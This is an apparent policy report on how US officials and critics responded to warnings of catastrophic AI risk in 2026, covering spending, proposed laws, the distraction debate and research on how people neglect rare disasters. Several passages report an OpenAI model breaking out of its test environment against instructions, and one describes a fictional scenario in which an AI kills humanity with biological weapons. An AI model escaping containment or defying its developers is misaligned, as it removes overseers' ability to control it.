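The estimates also look high when combined. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be about 85 per cent. The study warns against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, so one disaster could count under several headings. It describes the percentages as a record of what experts believe, not as tested frequencies. The study is therefore more useful for ranking risks than for deciding how much to spend on each. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the 95 per cent range for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, includes the central estimates for all the other risks in the table.

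### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press.

Coxon argued that both companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In his view, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

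Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's P(doom), a 10 per cent chance of AI killing 8 billion people within ten years, works out at 80 million expected deaths a year. That is more than 5,000 times Righetti's estimate for biological attacks by lone individuals and small groups. Few people would base a budget on that number, but even if Hubinger's probability were a thousand times too high, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year, still more than five times Righetti's figure. Anyone who gives Hubinger's estimate some weight should therefore expect much more effort to go into preventing loss of control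 than into preventing biological attack.

Members of Congress reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). By 15 September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch", and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were discussing a law that would require developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

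None of these proposals moved quickly. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. By the end of the month, talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee could not take up the two senators' bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

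On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

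On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted a charter in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the companies, under which they are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The accord behind these deadlines is still not legally binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

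By then, Congress had more detailed bills before it but had not passed them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up an evaluation system under the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

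In the three months after the warnings, the federal government produced an accord, a task force, deadlines and draft laws, but no new statute on catastrophic AI risk. Rhetoric changed first and voluntary commitments followed, but there were still no binding rules. If panic readily led to costly and ill-considered laws, this would have been a likely time for them to pass.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether officials considered the odds. Nobody can know how Congress would have reacted if Hubinger had said 0.1 per cent. There were other pressures, including the models' escapes over the summer, an approaching election and public opposition to data centres. The steps in the accord required so little that an official could have justified them at a very low probability, or adopted them without thinking about probability at all.

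Biology had only a small role. The warnings were about AI escaping human control, and the auditors and board committees are meant to check safety controls in general. Two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published its five cases of possible biological misuse, which drew some of the attention back to engineered viruses. Bettelheim and Owens reported growing calls for mandatory government review, but the accord left reviews of biological risk voluntary.

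### Whether the spending is too high

Little public money can be traced to AI-assisted biological attack. The total is some fraction of the two institutes' combined budgets of roughly 100 million dollars a year, plus staff time at other agencies. The US government spends far more on biodefence in general. In 2024 Congress provided about 2.8 billion dollars for the main programmes that develop, buy and store drugs and vaccines for health emergencies. But most of that spending began before advanced chatbots existed and would be useful without them.

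Some biodefence funding has also fallen. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly 500 million dollars, although the technology had produced some of the first Covid-19 vaccines and could also help against an engineered virus. Biology was not singled out for cuts, as the main civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff that year. Neither decision suggests that officials were spending without limit to prevent a frightening scenario.

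Companies probably spend more than governments do, but they don't publish what they spend on each risk. At Amodei's figure of 5 per cent, a company that spent a billion dollars a year on running models would spend 50 million dollars on filters alone. On the more sceptical forecasts in the previous section, eliminating the whole risk of an epidemic was worth about 40 million dollars a year, so if those forecasts are right, companies are already over-investing.

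The estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts lead to the opposite answer. They imply that safeguards would be worth roughly 7 billion dollars a year or more if AI becomes able to help many non-experts make a virus. If filters cost 5 per cent of what companies spend on running models, they would not cost that much until this spending reached 140 billion dollars a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for filters, because the 7 billion also includes the benefit of DNA screening and of keeping models private. It also leaves out the harm to scientists whose legitimate questions go unanswered.

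Better budget data would not settle whether total spending is too high, because forecasters' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of 200 and the costs are unlikely to be that uncertain. The data would help more in comparing risks. To show that biology takes money from work on cyberattack or loss of control, a critic would need to know how companies divide their safety staff and computing power, and how much governments spend on secret testing. Without those figures, the record shows that biology has a prominent place in the written rules, but not that it gets too much relative to other AI risks.

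Hersman and Nelson's complaint about the choice of attacker is easier to support. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold was about people with basic technical training, and OpenAI also spoke of novices, but the people in the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were working scientists.

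## What is the case that frightening scenarios distort AI policy?

Some critics of AI alarmism think the danger is small, some distrust the people who warn of it, and some fear what governments will do in response. Only a few say that fear stops officials from considering how likely the danger is. To show that frightening scenarios distort policy, critics need evidence that the scenarios influenced officials, that the officials ignored the odds, and that their response was excessive.

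### Too much effort against one threat

Mauroni asks how likely a biological attack is and how much spending that likelihood justifies, and he gives several reasons for thinking it unlikely. Drawing on Milton Leitenberg's 2005 assessment of the bioterrorism threat, he says an attacker must obtain the right strain, handle it, grow it, store it and produce enough of it, and then disperse it. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the steps in between, but thinks obtaining the strain and dispersing it would remain big obstacles. He also doubts that anyone would choose this route, because an angry loner can buy a rifle and a state with a weapons programme can use an older agent such as anthrax. He challenges his readers to name a terrorist group with such ambitions.

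The list fits anthrax better than it fits a contagious virus, the scenario that worries most forecasters. Anthrax has to reach each victim directly, whereas a virus spreads from person to person. Someone able to build a virus from its genetic sequence also would not need a sample of the strain. Building one is still very hard, as the beginners in the Active Site trial found.

Mauroni's doubts about motive are harder to answer, because there is little evidence on how many capable people would attempt an attack. But even with a tenth as many attempts, Righetti's main scenario would mean 1,400 expected deaths a year. At 8 million dollars per death, that would be an annual loss of about 11 billion dollars, and public spending of 100 million dollars would be worthwhile if it removed about 1 per cent of the risk. Mauroni could also reject the scenario's assumptions about AI's abilities, but he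 offers no probability of his own, so he can't show that the spending is excessive.

He also quotes a critic with nearly the opposite complaint. Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND, thinks that money for natural pandemics crowds out defences against engineered agents. Nabi's examples include an almost $10 billion expansion of the national stockpile, while the government neglects to track unusual equipment purchases. Mauroni also believes that the government has misallocated its money, but he would rather it protect against natural pandemics and improve laboratory security.

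Mauroni writes that specialists overreact because their community loves to listen to "its own doomsaying voice". That sounds more like an availability cascade than probability neglect.

### Panic and bad laws

Laws passed out of fear can remain in force after the fear has faded. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), the American writer Michael Lind argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He thinks regulators should treat AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, rather than as one technology that needs its own comprehensive regime.

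Lind claims two unlikely allies, President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. But in the post he quotes, Khan wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". She was objecting to the idea that AI companies are free of regulation until Congress acts, and someone who wants Congress to act could make the same objection.

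Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* draws a comparison with Covid and argues that when states act to prevent a catastrophe, they lose the feedback that would correct their mistakes. Officials can describe failures as necessary, make other people bear the consequences and keep secrets in the name of security. The long run of anthrax vaccine purchases after 2001 fits this description, although lobbying may explain it better than fear does.

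However, Covid is an imperfect example of people fearing a disaster more than its likelihood warrants. The pandemic had already arrived when governments closed schools and businesses, so the dispute was about whether the closures did more good than harm. The United States had also let its stockpile of masks run down before the pandemic, so lessons from Covid should account for that neglect as well as any later overreaction.

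Lind's reliance on existing law is also weak when the harm is very large. Courts mostly act after someone has suffered damage, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. An epidemic that killed 1.4 million people, the size implied by Righetti's figures, would do about 11 trillion dollars of harm at 8 million dollars per death. No AI company could pay that, so liability alone would give companies too little reason to prevent such an epidemic. Criminal penalties for executives would help, but only if a prosecutor could prove what the executives knew.

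Marc Hyden, in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, compares the warnings of September 2026 with failed prophecies, such as the supposed Mayan prediction that time would end on 21 December 2012. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds forecasts of famine and overpopulation from the 1960s and 1970s. It also says a pundit was wrong to predict in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, since Covid killed 7 million people in three years. This is an odd example of a false alarm, because anyone who had prepared for a pandemic in 2019 would have been right to, and the 7 million includes only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

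A run of false alarms is still some evidence. One simple way to weigh it is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened before:

chance next time = (times it happened + 1) / (number of trials + 2)

If 20 comparable warnings have all proved false, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a chance of 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent, of being right. That is lower than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, but far too high to ignore. The result depends on which warnings count as comparable, and a reading of the Mayan calendar has little in common with a forecast by AI researchers. The rule also assumes at the start that every success rate is equally likely, which is generous to people who predict disaster. And no record of past warnings could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because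 nobody would have survived to record it.

Hyden criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which includes prison sentences of up to 20 years. He fears that it would destroy the American AI industry while China carried on. But he doesn't claim that alarm already controls policy. He thinks the bill is unlikely to advance and considers heavy government controls "out of the question for now", which proved right for at least the next two months. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and Hyden leaves readers to decide whether Trump or the industry is telling the truth about the danger. Without a view on that, Hyden can't say whether a strict law would be disproportionate.

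The two critics also disagree about the remedy. Hyden wants companies to regulate themselves, but Lind is sceptical because most of the successful self-regulation he has seen is in industries that can do the public relatively little harm.

### A story that suits the industry

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of human extinction on public debate. He says technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that politicians and journalists lack the means to question it. His earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), gives examples. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September alarm, how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI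 model that had broken out of its test environment. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether he had any other evidence. He adds that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his 10 per cent.

Ball believes both men were sincere, but other critics are more sceptical. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, presents extinction warnings as advertisements for the technology's extraordinary power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious, since chief executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

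In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a strong reply to the suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The September warnings also worked badly as a sales pitch in the short term, because AI shares fell, as Lennard herself notes.

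Ball's own history of the idea supports Alexander. The AI industry may have amplified the warnings, but it did not invent them. Ball traces them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking, and neither man worked for an AI company.

Ball also objects to how people describe AI failures, and Alexander's evidence is less relevant to that complaint. News reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the company had poor security. An official who believes the model went rogue may fund research on controlling machine minds, while one who blames poor security may fine the company. But both descriptions can be true. The model did something OpenAI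 had told it not to do, and OpenAI had made that possible, so there are two reasons for stricter testing.

Ball writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", so he is not accusing officials of probability neglect. Where he does discuss numbers, he disputes Hubinger's estimate. He also thinks the industry's story is misleading in the other direction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and Ball describes the last British government as in thrall to promises of economic transformation. Officials who defer to the industry could regulate it too little as easily as too much.

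### Warnings that create danger

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks warnings about AI may lead Chinese leaders to conclude that a rival is trying to monopolise something that could kill everyone. Prominent people say that AI has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of ending humanity, while Americans as different as Senator Ted Cruz and Anthropic's Dario Amodei want to keep their country's lead in AI and lock China out.

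He takes the mechanism from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders respond more to their own interpretation of ambiguous signals than to objective facts. Leaders generally assume the worst of a rival, and suspicion in one area spreads to others. China might therefore believe that the United States wants biological weapons and take defensive steps that look threatening to Americans. Political scientists call this spiral the security dilemma.

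Something similar happened in the Cold War. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union went on to expand its own programme in secret. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme, later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed Nixon.

For China and AI, though, Paxton describes only what could happen. The Chinese fear that Hyden mentions is different. The country's top spy chief warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Shared alarm might also help rivals cooperate. Paxton himself urged Trump and Xi to begin work on AI and biological weapons at their September summit, so he doesn't want officials to stop worrying. His argument also depends on American leaders combining warnings with talk of superiority. If they kept the warnings but dropped the talk of superiority, China would have less to fear.

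Paxton's point would matter even if every warning were accurate, because a frank warning can harm diplomacy, and a government should weigh that harm against the benefits. In his account, the people most at risk of neglecting probability are foreign leaders who assume the worst about American intentions.

### Attention taken from present harms

The most common complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse. Ball thinks that fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes urgently need legislation. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says that claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen, intentionally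 or not.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea on public opinion in three online experiments in 2024. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

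Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

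| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
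| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven effects are positive, but they should be negative if catastrophic scenarios distracted people from present harms. The negative one narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the June experiment. In every group in that experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones and expected the two to have about the same impact.

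The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of displacement, but their design made it easy to find none. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, so they didn't have to choose between them. They also answered after reading five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. Because the control group read nothing, any unsettling article about AI might have raised concern about present harms a little.

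Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI doom, had already changed his mind. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the experiments, quotes his admission that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and reports that he thinks the argument fails for policy as well as for individual opinion. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on catastrophic risk and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

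### Is there a finite pool of worry?

The displacement argument resembles an older idea from research on environmental risk, that people have a "finite pool of worry" and care less about one threat when another becomes prominent. Researchers found signs of this after the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell. The rival idea, affect generalisation, is that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the evidence on the two ideas as mixed.

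Covid gave researchers an unusually strong test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, taken during a lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33 per cent chose Covid.

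People can evidently go on believing that a problem is serious while talking about it much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets, and the share that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in its first months.

A new crisis can draw attention away from some subjects while raising attention to others. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) used 645.5 million reposts to follow users of the social network Bluesky before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel in February 2026. Nearly half of the users who had concentrated on the war in Ukraine switched to the new war. But attention to Israel and Palestine, a closely related conflict, tended to rise along with attention to Iran. Some of the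 switching reversed within months.

By analogy, a scare about AI might increase attention to other problems with AI and reduce attention to unrelated subjects. The analogy is loose, because Bluesky users are not typical citizens and wars are not technologies. Still, it suggests that public interest in superintelligence is unlikely to take attention mainly from deepfakes and job losses.

### What opinion cannot show about government

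Institutions have limited time, money and specialist staff. A committee that spends an afternoon on a kill switch for AI can't spend it on deepfakes, even though a person can become more worried about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

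Governments can also change priorities while public opinion stays the same. *Unveiling the global nexus* cites research that found the pandemic delayed climate policy. Britain postponed the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow by a year, although concern about climate change there had barely changed. It presumably did so because thousands of delegates could not meet safely, not because ministers had become less worried about the climate. Even when one priority clearly displaces another, then, the cause need not be psychological.

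For AI, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for displacement in legislation and found little. Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. (One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute.)

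That veto is now weak evidence, because California adopted a law on catastrophic risk in autumn 2025. But Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that same season, so the state did not drop present harms when it took up larger ones. Congress has passed no bill on catastrophic risk, but it has legislated on present harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

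None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed more laws on fraud, or ignored AI. Better evidence would come from comparing committee calendars, staff assignments and budgets before and after a surge of alarm, and comparing those changes with the changes for a technology that caused no such surge.

Even if frightening scenarios draw attention away from present harms, that would not prove they distort policy, because an official who carefully compares expected losses will take time from a smaller risk to work on a larger one. Critics also need to show that present harms deserved that time more, which again depends on the probability of catastrophe.

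### Who says that fear crowds out the odds?

*No sacred cows*, a column in The Spectator Australia, makes the psychological charge most clearly, calling the argument for worrying about such threats "always emotional, never rational". Its evidence is the documentary *Chasing Utopia*, in which images from "a cheesy horror film" overwhelm a few facts about drones and deceptive chatbots. This is fair criticism of the film, but it does not show how the film affects officials. "Never rational" is also wrong, since Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute both put explicit probabilities on their scenarios.

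Other versions of the charge are more careful. Ball quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, who says that the September warnings attracted so much coverage because the subject "taps into our very primal fears". That would explain what editors publish, but not necessarily what governments decide. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid pictures of a superhuman AI make it easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that it poses the greatest risk. According to the 2026 review of anthropomorphism, describing AI systems as if they had minds may make speculative dangers vivid, but researchers still need to establish whether it contributes to distraction.

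In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) begins with a vivid example under the heading "Really? Really?" In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors.

Each detail in a story like *AI 2027* makes it less probable, because more things have to happen, yet psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. If officials made that mistake, they would overestimate the chance of that particular ending, which is a different error from probability neglect. It would also be a mistake to reject the whole risk because one detailed version of it is far-fetched.

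The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are the closest thing to a direct test of frightening AI stories, and they too showed a change in what people believed. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers did not give participants any odds, so the experiments could not show whether people neglect them.

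## What is the case that the usual error is too little concern?

People often treat an unlikely disaster as impossible. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found this in two experiments with real money. In the first, participants bid for insurance against losing 4 dollars, with a chance of loss from 1 to 90 per cent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1 per cent. The expected loss was then 4 cents, but some participants bid nothing and others bid far more.

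The second experiment kept the chance at 1 per cent and raised the loss to 40 dollars. Participants split in much the same way, and the split persisted over 50 rounds. They had little opportunity to learn from experience, since 50 rounds at those odds pass without a loss about 60 per cent of the time.

One explanation is that people treat a risk as zero when its probability is below some threshold, and pay generously for protection when it is above. If people have different thresholds, some will ignore a 1 per cent chance and others will pay to guard against it. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) proposed a threshold to explain why people in a series of laboratory studies bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Its other explanation was that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so an enormous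 loss doesn't seem enormously worse than a moderate one. Either effect would lead people to neglect catastrophes.

Sunstein describes risks below the threshold as "off-screen". He cites a study in which people learned that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Ninety per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Yet someone who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime faces a total risk of about 1 per cent. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) suggests that showing people the total risk over a longer period could persuade more of them to buy flood insurance, though whether the effect lasts is an open question.

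Ignoring a small risk isn't necessarily a bias. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people weigh costs and benefits properly but would have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. That effort may not be worthwhile for a single household. This excuse is much weaker for a government, because a million-dollar study of a risk to 330 million people costs about a third of a cent per person.

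Uncertainty about the odds may even reduce neglect. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. The probability of an AI catastrophe is very ambiguous, so on this evidence people should be less inclined to treat it as zero than if the odds were known.

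Sunstein himself later wrote about complacency. His New Republic essay *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, gives three reasons why people ignored official warnings. Some believe they are unusually safe from harm. Some remember earlier warnings that proved exaggerated. Others hate thinking about the worst case, so they find reasons to dismiss it. Complacency can spread through a group as members reassure one another.

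Memories of exaggerated warnings are the most relevant of these to AI. Hyden's list of failed prophecies gives readers several false alarms to remember. Belief in personal immunity is less relevant, because a driver can think that accidents happen to other people but can't think the same of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### Too much at 1 per cent, too little at 99

Someone who reacts almost equally to a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of harm, as people nearly did when asked what they would pay to avoid an electric shock, must be wrong about at least one of them. Whether she reacts too much or too little depends on the true probability. If her reaction is right for a probability somewhere in between, she overreacts to the 1 per cent chance and underreacts to the 99 per cent chance.

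Suppose that a government would spend 1 billion dollars a year to eliminate the risk of a disaster costing 1 trillion dollars, whatever the odds. The spending equals the expected loss at one probability only:

1 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 0.1 per cent a year

The government is spending ten times what the risk justifies if the true chance is 0.01 per cent, but only a tenth of what it justifies if the chance is 1 per cent. An observer who knew only that the government ignored the odds could not tell whether it was spending too much or too little.

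The same calculation applies to AI-assisted epidemics. The British and American testing institutes together cost about 100 million dollars a year. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do 800 billion dollars of harm, valuing each death at 8 million dollars. If the institutes' work removed a tenth of the risk, it would pay for itself whenever the yearly probability of such an epidemic was above 0.125 per cent. The median forecast for a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent, which would justify the spending, but most of the money would be wasted if the most sceptical quarter of forecasters, who put the probability at 0.005 per cent or less, are right.

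The two errors are not equally likely, though. Suter and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to the probability of a drug's side effects. At their average values, the weight is greater than the true probability until the probability reaches about 93 per cent. Even very pessimistic yearly estimates for AI are below that, so if people treated an AI catastrophe like a side effect they would overreact to it. (The figure is a rough guide, because the model was the best description of only a minority of the students.)

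That prediction holds only if the catastrophe arouses emotion and the emotion reflects how bad the catastrophe would be. People who think AI risk is neglected have reasons to doubt both conditions.

### A pleasant product and an unfamiliar danger

Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new form of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10 per cent chance of killing all human life over the next 50 years. He thinks most people would want to hold off. Evan Hubinger gave a similar probability of AI doing this within only ten years, yet AI development continues rapidly.

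Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, attributes the difference to the affect heuristic. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind. People know AI as something that makes everyday life a little easier, and the way it might kill people seems abstract and remote. He expects quoted probabilities to have little effect until AI causes harm that people notice in their own lives, such as a long power cut.

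His comparison is not quite fair, because readers have to accept the imaginary power plant's 10 per cent risk as part of the story but can disbelieve Hubinger's estimate. Someone who stays calm because they think that estimate is a thousand times too high is not neglecting probability. A better test would ask people to assume the same probability of extinction from both technologies and then compare how much they would give up to avoid each risk.

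Experimental evidence supports the idea that a pleasant product seems safer. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews a study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, who gave people information about the risks or benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Information that made the benefits seem greater also made the risks seem smaller, although it had no logical bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, gives himself as an example. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and AI caused him "not the least anxiety" until he studied the problem in detail.

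Yudkowsky also uses floods to show how a lack of precedent affects people. Many refuse flood insurance even when subsidies make it cost less than the expected loss. One study he quotes found that residents of flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to prepare for. Dams and levees could make this problem worse. Once they prevented the regular small floods, people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then did so much damage that the yearly average rose. Similarly, after a long run of minor AI failures, officials might come to expect only minor ones, and humanity has no experience of its own extinction to correct that impression.

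*The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites two surveys in which a slight majority thought humanity would never go extinct. Most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. Those answers are compatible with neglect, but they could also be sincere estimates, and they don't show what people would do if they accepted a higher probability.

### When the number of deaths stops mattering

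People may also fail to respond to the size of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 in the group asked about 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird and decide how much to pay based on how they feel about it, so the number of birds has little effect.

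Yudkowsky thinks the same happens with human lives. He cites one study that found no effect from a tenfold change in the number of lives saved. In another, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold. The water study is less clear-cut than the one about birds because a higher death rate also means a greater chance that the person answering will die, so participants may have been neglecting probability as much as the number of deaths.

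If concern about AI grew as slowly with the death toll as it did in the water study, a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would arouse only six or seven times as much concern as one that killed 1.4 million, although the toll would be more than 5,000 times as large. This is a long extrapolation from a survey about tap water, but it suggests how people could give too much weight to a small probability and still do too little, because they give far too little weight to the size of the harm.

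Extinction may differ from smaller disasters in kind as well as in size. Yudkowsky believes it triggers "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He offers this as an observation, without an experiment to support it.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combines several of these ideas in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In a tragedy of the commons, people each have an incentive to use up a shared resource, such as a fishery, and so harm one another. Societies can learn from the damage and agree on limits. Wiener describes rare catastrophes as a different problem, because nobody has experience of them to learn from.

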